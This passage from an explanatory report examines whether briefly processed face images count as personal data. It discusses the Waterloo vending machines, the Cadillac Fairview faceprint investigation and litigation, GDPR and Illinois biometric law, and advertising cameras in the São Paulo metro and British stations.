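| Heavily compressed face crop | 1,024 bytes | 4 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Ordinary photograph | 50,000 bytes | 3 minutes | 16 hours |

A single pin would be a poor way to leak images, and anyone recording its signal would notice it changing when the room was empty. The message format is much less restrictive. There is no evidence that the Person Sensor misused it, but the calculation shows that limiting output to a few bytes is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

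According to Stacey on IoT, a site about connected devices, Warden designed the Person Sensor so that outsiders could audit it. The site praised this but added that such a cheap and convenient module would also help put cameras in more everyday objects. Even with the images sealed inside the module, the Person Sensor could report that a particular person had arrived if that person's face was enrolled.

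Keeping the analysis on the device also does not limit what the sensor may classify. Warden and colleagues warn that organisations could build modules that distinguish people by ethnicity or gender presentation and use them to discriminate on a massive scale. The simple design that makes a fan easier to build would also make such a device easier to build. They also worry that careless or dishonest manufacturers could exploit the trust that sealed sensors earn by selling products that are not really sealed.

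If a later test found that a fixed model missed darker-skinned people more often, the owner could correct this only by replacing the module. Warden and colleagues would allow limited adaptation by loading new model parameters, preferably in the factory, without changing the program, and they consider the risk manageable. But a network's parameters determine what it detects, so someone who can replace them may be able to make a person detector respond only to women without changing the code.

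In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*, Stewart, Warden and colleagues (2023) designed a standard data sheet to tell buyers what is inside these sensors. Ordinary sensors already come with data sheets that list details such as size, power use and operating temperature. The new version adds sections on privacy and security, the model and its training data, environmental impact, and how well the complete device works under realistic conditions, including whether it works equally well for different people. The researchers filled in the template for two person detectors, one open-source and one commercial, and tested both devices.

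An engineer choosing a part for a kiosk could use such a sheet to compare suppliers, and a regulator could hold a manufacturer to it. It is of little use to a passer-by, who sees a small lens in a plastic case and doesn't know which module is behind it or whether a second camera is beside it.

### Checking a claim of local processing

A phone's owner can check whether face data stays on the device by routing the phone's traffic through a computer and recording where each message goes and how large it is. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size. If an age check sends 300 bytes in total, it can't have sent a video. If it sends several kilobytes of metadata, that could include a faceprint or a small picture of the face, and the owner can't tell from the size alone. A device could also store a picture and upload it the next day. It is therefore easier to catch a device sending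 face data than to prove that it never does.

It is also of little use to bystanders. The woman at the shop door cannot access the screen's network connection, and the screen goes online for ordinary reasons anyway, such as to fetch adverts and report its tallies.

Analysing the code can reveal functions that aren't currently in use, as it did with NameTag, but it takes skill and time and covers only the code the analyst can obtain. Georgia Tech's researchers could study what Yoti's software did in the browser, but they knew only part of what happened on its servers.

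Without the code, outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. Chung and Badhe used public documents to score four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft on five aspects of privacy, and graded the evidence separately. All four systems reached only the first level on two aspects, and the documents were not enough to score any of them on a third. The companies described in broad terms where data could go, but not how the systems controlled what passed from one step of a task to the next.

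A certifier can see more, since a company can give it the source code, access to servers and a sample device. Warden and colleagues suggest working with established product-testing organisations to develop a certification scheme for sensors. Their design would make certification easier, because a chip with no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile connection can't send pictures over a network, whatever its code contains. The certifier would still have to confirm that the chip on sale matches the one submitted and that the finished product doesn't contain another camera.

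These checks apply only to the software version somebody examined. If the maker can update the software, the next version may keep pictures, upload them or compute faceprints. An operator could have each new version tested before installing it, but that costs money and delays security fixes. Hardware limits last longer because an update can't add a radio to a module that has none, although it might make the module start storing faces if there is spare memory.

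Forbidding updates to phones would be reckless, because attackers would exploit any flaw that the maker couldn't repair. Phone users can at least postpone an app's update or delete the app, and researchers can compare versions, as WIRED did when Meta removed NameTag. But people who walk past an advertising screen can't tell when its supplier has changed the software, because the screen looks the same.

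## Whether a face held for milliseconds is personal data

A camera that analyses faces locally still has to hold each picture in memory while the model runs. Canadian regulators have twice rejected the argument, often made by operators, that nothing is collected if the picture is not kept, and there is little support for it in European law. Yet courts in Canada and the United States have ruled for companies whose software went further and computed faceprints. The results look contradictory mainly because the cases were decided under different legal tests.

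### Collection, identifiability and biometric data

Collecting information means obtaining it, however briefly. Keeping it afterwards (retention) is a separate matter, although some statutes cover only recorded information.

Information is identifiable if someone could work out whom it concerns, from the information alone or by combining it with something else. Canadian regulators require only a reasonable expectation of identification in Ontario, and a "serious possibility" of it under the federal law for businesses.

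EU law defines biometric data more narrowly than personal data. It must come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and it must allow or confirm that person's unique identification. An ordinary photograph doesn't qualify until someone processes it in this way.

The shop's screen can therefore meet one test and fail another:

| What the screen obtains | Could it identify the woman at the door? | Is it biometric data in EU law? |
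|---|---|---|
| A sharp frame, deleted after 100 milliseconds | Yes, by her looks | No |
| A frame in which her face is six pixels wide | Probably not by her face | No |
| The record "female, 35 to 44, 10:14" | Only with other information | No |
| A faceprint for recognising her next visit | Yes, by comparison with another picture | Yes |

The sharp frame stays in the same row of the table even if the shop deletes it quickly, because her face is as recognisable in the first tenth of a second as it would be a year later. The shop can, however, do less with the frame in a tenth of a second than in a year.

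### Twenty-nine snack machines

In October 2023 the University of Waterloo, a public university in Ontario, contracted with Adaria for 29 snack machines on its main campus. Adaria installed them in December. It had bought or leased them from the confectionery maker Mars, which had ordered them from the manufacturer Invenda. The university had no contract with Mars or Invenda and told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that it did not know the machines detected faces.

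In February 2024 one of the machines broke down and displayed the message "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe – Application Error". Students complained to the commissioner that the machines were capturing their faces without notice or consent. The university had the face software switched off that month, and the machines were gone by the end of March.

The program had "FacialRecognition" in its name, but according to the university it only received results from another company's audience-measurement software and turned them into statistics. That software looked for faces in each frame of a continuous video stream and captured an image of each face. It then extracted the face's features and compared them with a library built from hundreds of thousands of faces to estimate age and gender. A separate process counted people by comparing each frame with the one before.

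When somebody bought a snack, the machine uploaded a record to Invenda's cloud service. According to the technical manuals, the record contained the time, an age as a whole number, a gender ("Female" or "Male"), and the number of people. The university said the machines also recorded the product and where customers touched the screen. For at least a fifth of sales, the software returned "unknown" instead of an age and gender.

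Separate payment software logged the time and amount of each card payment, and this data also went to Invenda's cloud. The university said nobody could match the payments to the age and gender records because different programs handled them. But both sets of records included times, so anyone with both sets could try to pair them. The commissioner's report describes no test of whether this would have worked.

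### What the commissioner found

As operators usually do, the university claimed that the system detected faces without recognizing them, processed images in real time without recording them, and produced anonymous output. It also argued that the sensor was not a camera because its resolution was too low.

John Gayle, the commissioner's investigator, first considered the resolution of the sensors, which produced frames of 1,280 by 720 or 640 by 480 pixels. He cited research that puts the minimum for identifying a stranger from the front at about 20 pixels across the face, and he noted that customers stood close to a fixed camera in rooms that were probably well lit. He compared that minimum with the 640-pixel width of the whole frame, which is a little loose because the minimum applies to the face alone. But a face a tenth as wide as that frame would still be 64 pixels across, and the technical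 manuals included a sample input image of photographic quality. The same reasoning would apply to the shop door, where the woman's face is 60 pixels wide.

Once the picture showed an identifiable person, it didn't matter that the software only detected and classified her face and did not recognise her. The claim about real-time processing failed because section 38(1) of Ontario's Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which covers public institutions, extends the definition of personal information to unrecorded information for the rules on collection. The Act's usual definition is "recorded information about an identifiable individual", which might exclude an image that disappears within milliseconds. Gayle also doubted that the software worked entirely in real time, because it had to hold several frames at once to compare them.

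He did not reject the claim that the output was anonymous. The investigation found no evidence that the companies had kept or used any personal information beyond the momentary images. It also did not find that the machines had recognised anyone, or that the uploaded ages and genders were themselves personal information.

The collection was still unlawful. A public institution in Ontario may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, the information is used for law enforcement, or the collection is necessary to a lawful activity. Selling snacks is a lawful activity, but a machine can do it without capturing the buyer's face. The collection was therefore not necessary, even if knowing customers' ages might be helpful.

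A year earlier, the same office had looked at McMaster University, which recorded audio and video of students taking exams at home during the pandemic. It accepted that the recordings were necessary because instructors had no other direct way to check for cheating. The snack machine failed the same test even though it held images for only milliseconds, because the test depended on the reason for the collection rather than how long the images lasted.

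Gayle found no fault with the privacy clauses in the university's contract, but he criticised the university for buying "intelligent" machines without assessing the privacy risks. *Ontario privacy finding* (2025), a post on a Canadian privacy lawyer's blog, calls this too harsh because the function was hidden from the university and apparently from Adaria. The post adds that the university might have escaped responsibility if it had only rented out the floor space. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the students would have faced the same cameras under either arrangement.

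The report first appeared on 11 June 2025, according to *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations* (2025), an article in the student newspaper Imprint. The commissioner's office revised it on 27 August because a software company named in the report pointed out that its product wasn't in the machines. The revision didn't change Gayle's findings. The university had given the wrong name, which he took as further evidence that it had not understood what it was buying.

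### Is the definition too wide?

One can object that this reasoning applies too broadly. A fan that turns towards the nearest person, a kiosk that wakes when someone approaches and a newsroom's blurring tool all hold faces in memory for a moment. If each of them collects personal information, the term covers machines that hardly anyone minds and no longer distinguishes them from a screen that logs the age of everyone who passes.

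Calling a brief capture a collection means that the operator needs a reason for it, not that it is forbidden. If brief captures didn't count, an operator could avoid privacy law by deleting images quickly while keeping what it had learned from them. At Waterloo, the images were taken only to estimate age and gender, and those estimates remained after the images were deleted.

How well this reply works depends on how the law treats the reason for collecting the data. Ontario requires public bodies to do without personal information if they can achieve their purpose without it. A university that wanted the fan would have trouble showing that it needed a camera. It could avoid the problem by using a sensor too coarse to capture a recognisable face. Shrinking a sharp frame before detection would not solve this, because the camera would already have captured the sharp version. A wide definition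 of personal data therefore encourages operators to use low-resolution sensors, which protect people more reliably than a promise to delete images.

### Five million faceprints from mall maps

The commissioner in the Waterloo case relied partly on an earlier case in which the operator had kept far more data. In the summer of 2018, Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest mall owners, ran face analysis for about two months in the touch-screen maps of 12 Canadian malls. The cameras sat behind the glass at the edge of the screens. This project also came to light through a display, when a visitor to a Calgary mall photographed a screen showing code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the photo on Reddit.

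Cadillac Fairview told the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners that the software estimated age and gender and retained only this anonymous output. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) reports that the investigators then obtained the database from the company's supplier, Mappedin, and found 5,061,324 faceprints in it. Each came with an estimated age and gender, a time, and the identity of the mall, the map and the camera.

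The faceprints came from FaceNet, a recognition model that the software used to tell apart the faces in view. Each was 128 numbers long, so at four bytes per number, all five million would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept the faceprints, and said that the programmer responsible had left. The company had taken the server holding the data out of service, but the investigators considered it easy to restart. Mappedin also held 16 hours of test video, some of it with sound.

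The commissioners sorted the material as follows:

- **The images.** They lasted only milliseconds, but they showed identifiable people and were personal information. The three statutes, unlike Ontario's general definition, do not require a record.
- **The faceprints.** These were sensitive biometric information, and computing them was a further collection on top of the images.
- **The ages and genders.** On their own they were not personal information. Stored alongside a faceprint, a place and a time, they were, because the combination created a serious possibility of identifying someone.

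The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used the faceprints to identify a shopper. They objected to the faceprints being collected and kept without valid consent.

Cadillac Fairview also tracked mall visitors' phones through its Wi-Fi network, using scrambled device identifiers and rough zones (the Eaton Centre in Toronto had 29). The commissioners concluded that there was no serious possibility of linking this data to a phone's owner, so it was not personal data and the company did not need consent. A faceprint is different because anyone with a photograph of the person can compare it with the faceprint.

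Cadillac Fairview rejected the findings, but it had already switched off the software, and it deleted whatever it did not need for legal purposes. The commissioners closed the matter as resolved. British Columbia's commissioner, Michael McEvoy, called their conclusion about the cameras "straight-forward" in OIPC Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images*.

### Why the shoppers' class action failed

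The Supreme Court of British Columbia responded very differently to the shoppers' lawsuit. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025), Justice Forth refused to let Joshua Cleaver and Curtis Kieres sue on behalf of everyone who had looked at the maps. She found no basis in fact for the claim that the cameras had recorded facial images, and described the stored data as anonymous.

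Much of this depended on the evidence. The judge admitted the commissioners' report as background but not as proof that its contents were true. The plaintiffs' technical expert had based his account of the image capture on that report, without examining the software's code, so the judge could not rely on his account either. The remaining evidence on the image capture came from Cadillac Fairview's expert, Richard Zhang, a professor of computer science.

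Zhang said that nobody can turn a faceprint back into a picture of a face, and that two similar faceprints may belong to different people. He tested the second point with 35 photographs of the plaintiffs, searching the database for the closest faceprint to each. None of the 15 closest matches for Cleaver came from British Columbia, where he had used the maps. The closest matches for Kieres dated from 13 and 21 July, although he had visited the Calgary mall between 9 and 12 July. Zhang concluded that every match was false.

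The experiment is weaker evidence than the figure of 100% suggests. It doesn't establish that either man's face was in the database, and if it wasn't, any closest match had to be wrong. Searching five million strangers is also the hardest version of the task. The plaintiffs' expert showed that filtering by mall, date, sex and age left 1,503 records that might include Kieres. If one comparison in 10,000 produced a false match, a photograph of him would match about 500 strangers in the full database but probably none among the 1,503. Zhang replied that even a single remaining record would prove nothing, because no faceprint in the data came with a confirmed identity and false matches were common. Those are good reasons not to rely on a match in court, but they don't show that a match would be useless to someone trying to find out where a person had been. Matching also doesn't require reconstructing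 the face, so it offers little protection that the process can't be reversed.

The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal on 21 August 2026. One of the three grounds for the refusal was that a class action was not the best way to handle the dispute. The plaintiffs had not challenged that ground, which was enough to defeat their appeal. Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, quotes Justice Mayer's comment that the problem was "not merely a technical one", since no damage was apparent. The court also agreed that the material before it gave no factual basis for the central claim. It left in place the ruling that the commissioners' report was hearsay, according to *BC Court Of Appeal* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

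The regulators and the courts can both be right in law because they decided different questions. The commissioners inspected the system and decided whether the company had complied with privacy statutes. The judges decided, without a trial, whether admissible evidence justified a joint lawsuit. In his Waterloo report, Gayle argued that the judge's 2025 statement that the cameras had not "recorded" images of faces makes sense only if she meant permanent recording, because Cadillac Fairview's own expert had accepted that the software captured such images. Her remark about anonymous data likewise concerned the stored numbers, not the images that had passed through memory.

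The commissioners regarded the five million faceprints as sensitive personal information, while the judge, on the evidence she had, saw nothing in them that could identify anybody. The appeal does not settle that question for a future case with better evidence. But the commissioners' reasoning on the momentary images still stands, and operators who cite *Cleaver* as a ruling that such images are not personal information overstate what it decided.

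### Passing faces under the GDPR

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, directly or indirectly. It defines processing as any operation on that data, including collecting, using or erasing it. Neither definition requires the data to be held for a minimum time.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) apply these definitions to cameras. People entering a monitored space may be identifiable by their looks alone. The regulation does not apply to a dummy camera, or to a parking camera adjusted to capture no passers-by or licence plates, and it applies to pictures from high altitude only if someone can relate them to a particular person. Here too, the exemption depends on not capturing identifiable people, so deleting their images quickly is not enough.

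Brief processing does leave people with less data to request. If the shop had stored nothing and the woman at the door asked for her data a minute later, the shop could only reply that it was no longer processing any. The law would have applied for the fraction of a second in which the shop processed her face, but she would have had no way to check what the shop did with it.

To decide whether the stricter rules in Article 9 apply, the board considers whether the data relates to a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics, whether it results from specific technical processing, and whether the purpose is to identify somebody uniquely. Sorting customers only by age and gender doesn't serve that purpose. If the screen also stored templates to recognise returning customers, or to show them follow-up adverts elsewhere in the shop, it would be identifying them uniquely even without their names.

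The board takes the same view of people who are not on any list. In one of its examples, a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to this, but the system has to compute a template for every guest to find them, so the hotel needs the other guests' explicit consent as well.

The mall faceprints would be a harder case in Europe than in Canada because purpose matters so much in European law. The software used them to tell apart the people standing at a map, and it gave a returning visitor a new number. A European regulator would have to decide whether that amounts to unique identification. The Canadian commissioners treated the faceprints as sensitive because of what someone could do with them, whatever the company intended.

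In its example of a shop that sorts customers by age and gender, the board assumes that the screen handles no other sensitive data. Article 9 also covers ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, so a classifier that guessed any of these could fall under it even without creating a template. The AI Act has separate rules on inferring certain traits.

### The attempt to redefine personal data

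In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for a company that had no means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. If the company passed the information to someone who did have such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient, according to the proposed recital, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated with member states' comments in March.

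An advertising company that runs a screen might argue that it has no list of passers-by and deletes every frame within 200 milliseconds, so it cannot realistically identify anyone. Under the existing approach, it has to overcome the board's view that people are identifiable by their looks. Under the proposed one, the dispute would centre on whether the company itself could identify them. A university that logged the same ages and times could be in a weaker position, since it also holds timetables and door-card records.

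The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026, writing that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Member states were also reluctant. In comments from March, Austria welcomed a draft that kept the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing an updated one.

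EU member states settled their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes that only someone with additional information can trace back. They must now negotiate the text with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the definition in force has not changed.

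Other rules would change even if the definition stayed the same. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that the member states' text would explicitly allow companies to rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, and would drop the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. A bystander's face recorded by someone's glasses would still be personal data, but she would have less power to keep it out of a training set.

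### Illinois: must a face scan be able to identify?

The United States has no federal law that regulates businesses' use of personal data as generally as the GDPR does. The most important American statute for face analysis is a narrow Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a "biometric identifier". The term includes fingerprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry", but not photographs. The act also defines "biometric information", which is data based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone.

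People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In British Columbia, by contrast, the lack of demonstrable harm counted against the shoppers. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation in Illinois.

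Under Illinois's biometric privacy statute, a frame in memory is a photograph, so it is not a biometric identifier. The dispute is over the data that software derives from the frame. Plaintiffs point out that the statute lists face scans as biometric identifiers and applies the words "used to identify" only to biometric information, a separate category. Companies answer that data which can't identify anyone is not a biometric identifier.

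In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court accepted the companies' reading. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software computed a faceprint, which the company called a face signature, for each face and compared it with stored templates of users who had turned on the tagging feature. Zellmer had no template, so his signatures matched nothing, and Facebook did not keep them.

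The trial judge had ruled for Meta because he thought it unworkable to require consent from people who had no relationship with the company. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, which would have left every bystander unprotected. Meta still won because its evidence showed that the signatures could not identify Zellmer, so they were neither biometric identifiers nor biometric information.

The result depended on whether Facebook had a template to compare with the signature. When it did, a signature computed in the same way led to a name, which was the purpose of computing it. Zellmer was in much the same position as the hotel guest who is not a VIP. Under the European guidelines, the hotel needs that guest's consent because it computes the template in order to identify people, but the Ninth Circuit, applying Illinois law, counted the lack of a match in Facebook's favour. Illinois courts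 could still disagree, because a federal court's reading of a state statute does not bind them.

Federal judges in Illinois have considered a similar question under the state's biometric privacy law. In *Castelaz v. Estée Lauder* (2024), a judge dismissed a claim about a virtual make-up tool because the users had not plausibly alleged that the company could identify them from the scans. In *Daichendt v. CVS*, which concerned software that checked passport photographs, the judge dismissed the first complaint in 2022 but let an amended one proceed in 2023, after the customers added that they had given CVS their names and contact details. A scan that does not identify anyone on its own can therefore fall under the law if the company also knows whose face it is. A shop might know this from a loyalty card or a card payment.

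### Who possesses a scan on someone else's phone?

The Illinois statute applies to companies that collect or possess biometric data, which raises the question of whether a company does either when the processing happens on a user's device. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), iPhone and Mac users sued over the fingerprint and face scans that unlock Apple's devices. The Illinois Appellate Court rejected their claims because users chose whether to turn the features on, kept the scans on their own devices, and could delete them. It held that Apple did not possess or collect the data by writing the software.

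The answer is less obvious when the phone's owner can't turn the analysis off. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), a federal judge allowed a claim about Apple's photo app, which computed faceprints of the people in an owner's pictures. The plaintiffs alleged that users could not switch this off and that Apple alone therefore decided what the phone collected. But in *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), another federal judge dismissed a similar claim about an app that automatically sorted pictures by face. She distinguished control over the software from control over the data it produced, and found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Samsung controlled the data. She also noted that the app only grouped unnamed faces and left any naming to the phone's owner.

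These decisions make sense for a woman who unlocks her own phone, but after *Samsung* the friends in her photo album may have no company to hold responsible. The statute's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so in principle a friend could sue the phone's owner, or a bystander could sue someone wearing smart glasses. Few people would want to bring such a case, and it would not make the company that designed the feature liable.

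*Barnett* is of little help to an operator. If a shop's own screen computes faceprints and the shop can use or delete them, the reasoning that Apple did not possess faceprints implies that the shop does. Local processing then makes the shop the likely defendant.

### The shop screen under each law

The table applies these rules to four things the screen might do with the woman's face. The Ontario column assumes that the screen is in a public university, because Ontario's statute covers public institutions. The column for Canada's private-sector laws follows the commissioners' view of faceprints, which the court in *Cleaver* did not share on the evidence it had. The Illinois column assumes that other courts follow *Zellmer*.

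| What the screen does | Ontario, public sector | Canada, private sector | EU (GDPR) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a recognisable frame for milliseconds | Collects personal information | Collects personal information | Processes personal data, but not biometric data | Not covered: a photograph |
| Keeps "female, 35 to 44" with the time | Personal information if other records could reveal who she is | Personal information if there is a serious possibility of identifying her | Personal data if she is identifiable; outside Article 9 | Not covered: the label can't identify her |
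| Computes a faceprint to follow her while she is in view, then deletes it | Not yet decided for faceprints; the frame still counts | Collects sensitive biometric information | Personal data; Article 9 depends on the purpose | Probably not covered if it can't be linked to her |
| Keeps faceprints to recognise returning visitors | Personal information if they could identify her | Collects and keeps sensitive biometric information | Biometric data under Article 9 | Probably covered if the shop can link them to her, and the shop possesses them |

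## Watching and sorting people without identifying them

An advertising screen could estimate a woman's age and sex, choose an advert for her and keep only a daily tally. Nobody could work out afterwards that she had been there, so the tally would fall outside most privacy rules for faceprints. People still object to such screens. "I didn't sign up for this," a commuter near Toronto's Union Station told Global News. Operators usually reply that watching people does no harm if it identifies nobody.

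### Whether surveillance requires identification

Scholars disagree about how to define surveillance, but several well-known definitions don't require the watcher to know who anyone is. Roger Clarke, in *Information Technology and Dataveillance* (1988), defined surveillance as the systematic monitoring of people's actions or communications. The sociologist David Lyon emphasized its purpose in *Surveillance Society* (2001), describing it as collecting and processing personal data, "whether identifiable or not", to influence or manage the people it concerns. Gary Marx, also a sociologist, described modern surveillance in *Windows into the Soul* (2016) as scrutiny of individuals, groups and settings by technical means that extract or create information.

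Consider an usher who counts the audience in a theatre, a doorman who stops anyone who looks under 18, and a screen that changes its offer to suit the face in front of it:

| Case | Clarke: systematic monitoring | Lyon: data used to influence or manage | Marx: scrutiny by technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usher | Barely, since she notes only that people came in | Only if the theatre uses the count to manage the crowd | No |
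| Doorman | Yes | Doubtful, since he manages people but keeps no data | No |
| Screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The doorman is the hardest case because he affects people far more than the usher does but may fall outside two of the definitions. He uses only his eyes and judgement. The screen meets all three definitions without identifying anyone.

Swimmers are glad that a lifeguard monitors them systematically, so systematic monitoring alone does not make the screen wrong. The operators' reply is better understood as a claim about harm.

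### The argument from anonymous output

Digital Signage Today's *AI Audience Analytics for Digital Signage* (2026), an article from a supplier, advertises software that measures attention and demographics while "storing no images or personal data". The trade journalist Haynes (2025), in *Toronto DooH Screens Trigger Privacy Fuss Over Absolutely Nothing*, dismissed the complaints about the Union Station screens as a "nothing-burger". The reasoning behind such replies can be set out as follows:

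1. The system's output identifies nobody.
2. If the output identifies nobody, an operator can't use it against a particular person.
3. If an operator can't use a system against a particular person, the system does no harm.

Whether the output is as anonymous as the operator promises depends on how detailed it is. A timed entry from a campus snack machine might narrow the possible customers to four people, but a weekly total for a shopping centre would not point to such a small group.

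The operator can act on a particular person without knowing their name, because that person is standing in front of the screen. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that anonymity is valuable because it keeps people out of reach, and that withholding a name no longer does this if a company can single someone out and treat them differently.

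Suppose the screen offers €10 off a €50 jacket to anyone it estimates to be under 30. A woman of 33 sees the full price, and so does a woman of 28 whose age the software estimates as 31. At closing time the shop's log lists 140 discounts and no names, yet both women could have paid €10 more than the next customer. If the younger one complains, her case is harder to prove because the system quickly deleted her picture and no record of the estimate remains.

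Classifying people by gender can harm them even when everyone is offered the same price. Access Now, a digital-rights group, argued in a Brazilian case that automatic gender detection violates the rights of trans and non-binary people, as Biometric Update reported. A screen that takes a trans woman for a man and shows her an advert for beard oil harms her immediately, possibly in front of her colleagues.

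Decisions based on anonymous analysis can also harm a group without singling out a particular victim. If a shopping centre's tallies show that people over 65 stay a long time and buy little, the owner might remove the benches. Older visitors would lose their seats, including those no camera had analysed. The owner could have made the same decision after a clipboard survey, so the harm comes from the decision and not from the camera alone, but cheap analysis makes such decisions easier to make in more places.

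People who know that a camera is analysing their faces may also change their behaviour, for example by keeping a straight face or using another exit. This objection is weaker for advertising screens than for police cameras, because advertisers can't arrest people. Nobody seems to have measured the effect at advertising screens. Hiding the camera could prevent the effect, but it would not make the analysis more acceptable.

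### The norms of a place

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, Nissenbaum argues that people expect information about them to flow in ways that suit the setting, more than they expect it to stay secret. A patient tells a doctor things she would not tell her employer, and the doctor may pass them to a specialist but not to a newspaper.

To describe a flow of information, the theory specifies whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Two uses of a camera at a railway station differ on several of these points:

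| Element | Staff watch for passengers in distress | A screen measures reactions to adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A passenger | A passenger |
| Sender | The station's camera | The screen's camera |
| Recipient | Station staff | The operator and its advertisers |
| Information | She looks unwell | She is about 40 and smiled |
| Terms | For her safety | Without asking, for the operator's profit |

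Neither use requires the passenger's name, and anyone on the platform could have seen her face. But passengers expect staff to look out for them and do not expect to take part in market research, so the measuring screen departs from the station's norms. The theory explains why someone can reasonably object to how her face is used even though she showed it in public.

Norms change, however, and some should. If measuring screens became common enough, people would come to expect them, and the screens would then be acceptable under a theory based only on expectations. Nissenbaum responds that a breach of existing norms creates a presumption against a new practice, which its defenders can overcome by showing that it does better than the old one for the people involved, for wider values such as fairness, and for the purposes of the setting. An operator might make the checkable claim that advertising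 revenue keeps fares down, which came up in São Paulo.

### When staff do the same

A good shop assistant also notices that a customer is about 60 and shows him a different coat. She may recognise him from last week, gossip about him and hold prejudices that no audit will measure. A screen that deletes each frame within 200 milliseconds retains less information about him than she does. It is fair to ask why anyone should object to the screen if nobody objects to the assistant.

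The comparison with a shop assistant shows that guessing someone's age and acting on the guess isn't wrong in itself. But the customer can see the assistant looking at him, and he can tell her that the coat is for his son or walk away. She can also serve only a few people at a time. If 480 people an hour pass each screen for 12 hours a day, a chain with 100 screens will sort faces 576,000 times a day. Somebody at head office chooses the rules for sorting them, so one bad rule affects every branch at once.

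The reply works best for systems that resemble the doorman. People know why he is looking at them, and they can show him an identity card if he wrongly stops them. They could reasonably accept a screen that does the same job openly and lets them correct its mistakes, but not one that adjusts its offers without telling them.

### The advertising doors of the São Paulo metro

ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, introduced "interactive doors" in April 2018. According to Access Now's *Brazil Expert Opinion Facial Categorization*, these were advertising panels with a camera. METRO Magazine reported that the supplier, AdMobilize, said ViaQuatro could use its "anonymous" analytics to learn how many people watched an advert and how they responded emotionally. More than a million passengers used the line every day.

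Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, sued ViaQuatro in August 2018. A court ordered the company to switch the cameras off within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day, and then to cover them with stickers. ViaQuatro gave the familiar defence that the doors detected faces without recognising them, stored no images and produced only statistics. It said the statistics covered gender, age group, emotions and attention time.

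District court judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled against ViaQuatro partly on the question of proof (São Paulo Court of Appeals, 2021). She held that the company had to show that its system stored nothing and recognised nobody, but it had never asked for an expert to examine the doors. It relied instead on an expert report from another case, in which three people had sued the company and lost. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec had had no chance to question the expert, who in any case had tested identical equipment rather than the doors in the stations.

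In the Canadian mall case, the shoppers had to supply evidence of how the software worked, and they failed, while in São Paulo the company had to supply it. When outsiders can't inspect a system, the party with the burden of proof is likely to lose.

Conceição added that ViaQuatro would have broken the law even if the doors had recognised nobody, because it took passengers' images without their knowledge for commercial purposes. She wrote that mere detection "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data". This tentative view goes further than European regulators do when they consider age and gender labels under the GDPR. She accepted security cameras, whose purpose is to protect passengers, but objected to cameras that served advertisers. Applying Nissenbaum's theory would lead to much the same distinction.

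The public prosecutors considered the "mandatory character of the demographic survey" the gravest abuse. This is a good answer to the argument that the output is anonymous, because people can refuse to answer even an anonymous questionnaire. The doors collected demographic data from passengers who needed the train and had no such choice. The prosecutors also rejected the claim that the doors helped to keep fares low, since the profit went only to ViaQuatro.

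The judgment required ViaQuatro to get passengers' consent before using the technology again. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages, but the court awarded R$100,000. On 10 May 2023 an appeal court raised this to R$500,000, payable to a public fund, and the company could still appeal, according to Idec (2023). ViaQuatro would have owed the same amount in fines for leaving the cameras on for ten days, so the early order to switch them off probably mattered more than the damages. Access Now estimated that the 2021 decision would protect about 350,000 passers-by, which puts the increased award at roughly R$1.40 per person.

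### Network Rail's camera trials

Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, began a camera trial in 2022. Its aims included spotting trespassers, overcrowding, bicycle thefts and slippery floors. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) names London Euston, London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly among eight stations that took part. The campaign group obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request.

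One part of the trial had little to do with safety. At each station, a camera near the ticket barriers took a picture every second while people crossed a virtual line, and the system sent the pictures to Amazon's Rekognition service. DailyAI's *AI-powered cameras spark privacy concerns as usage grows* quotes a Network Rail document on how the results might be used: "Potentially, the customer emotion metric could be used to measure satisfaction."

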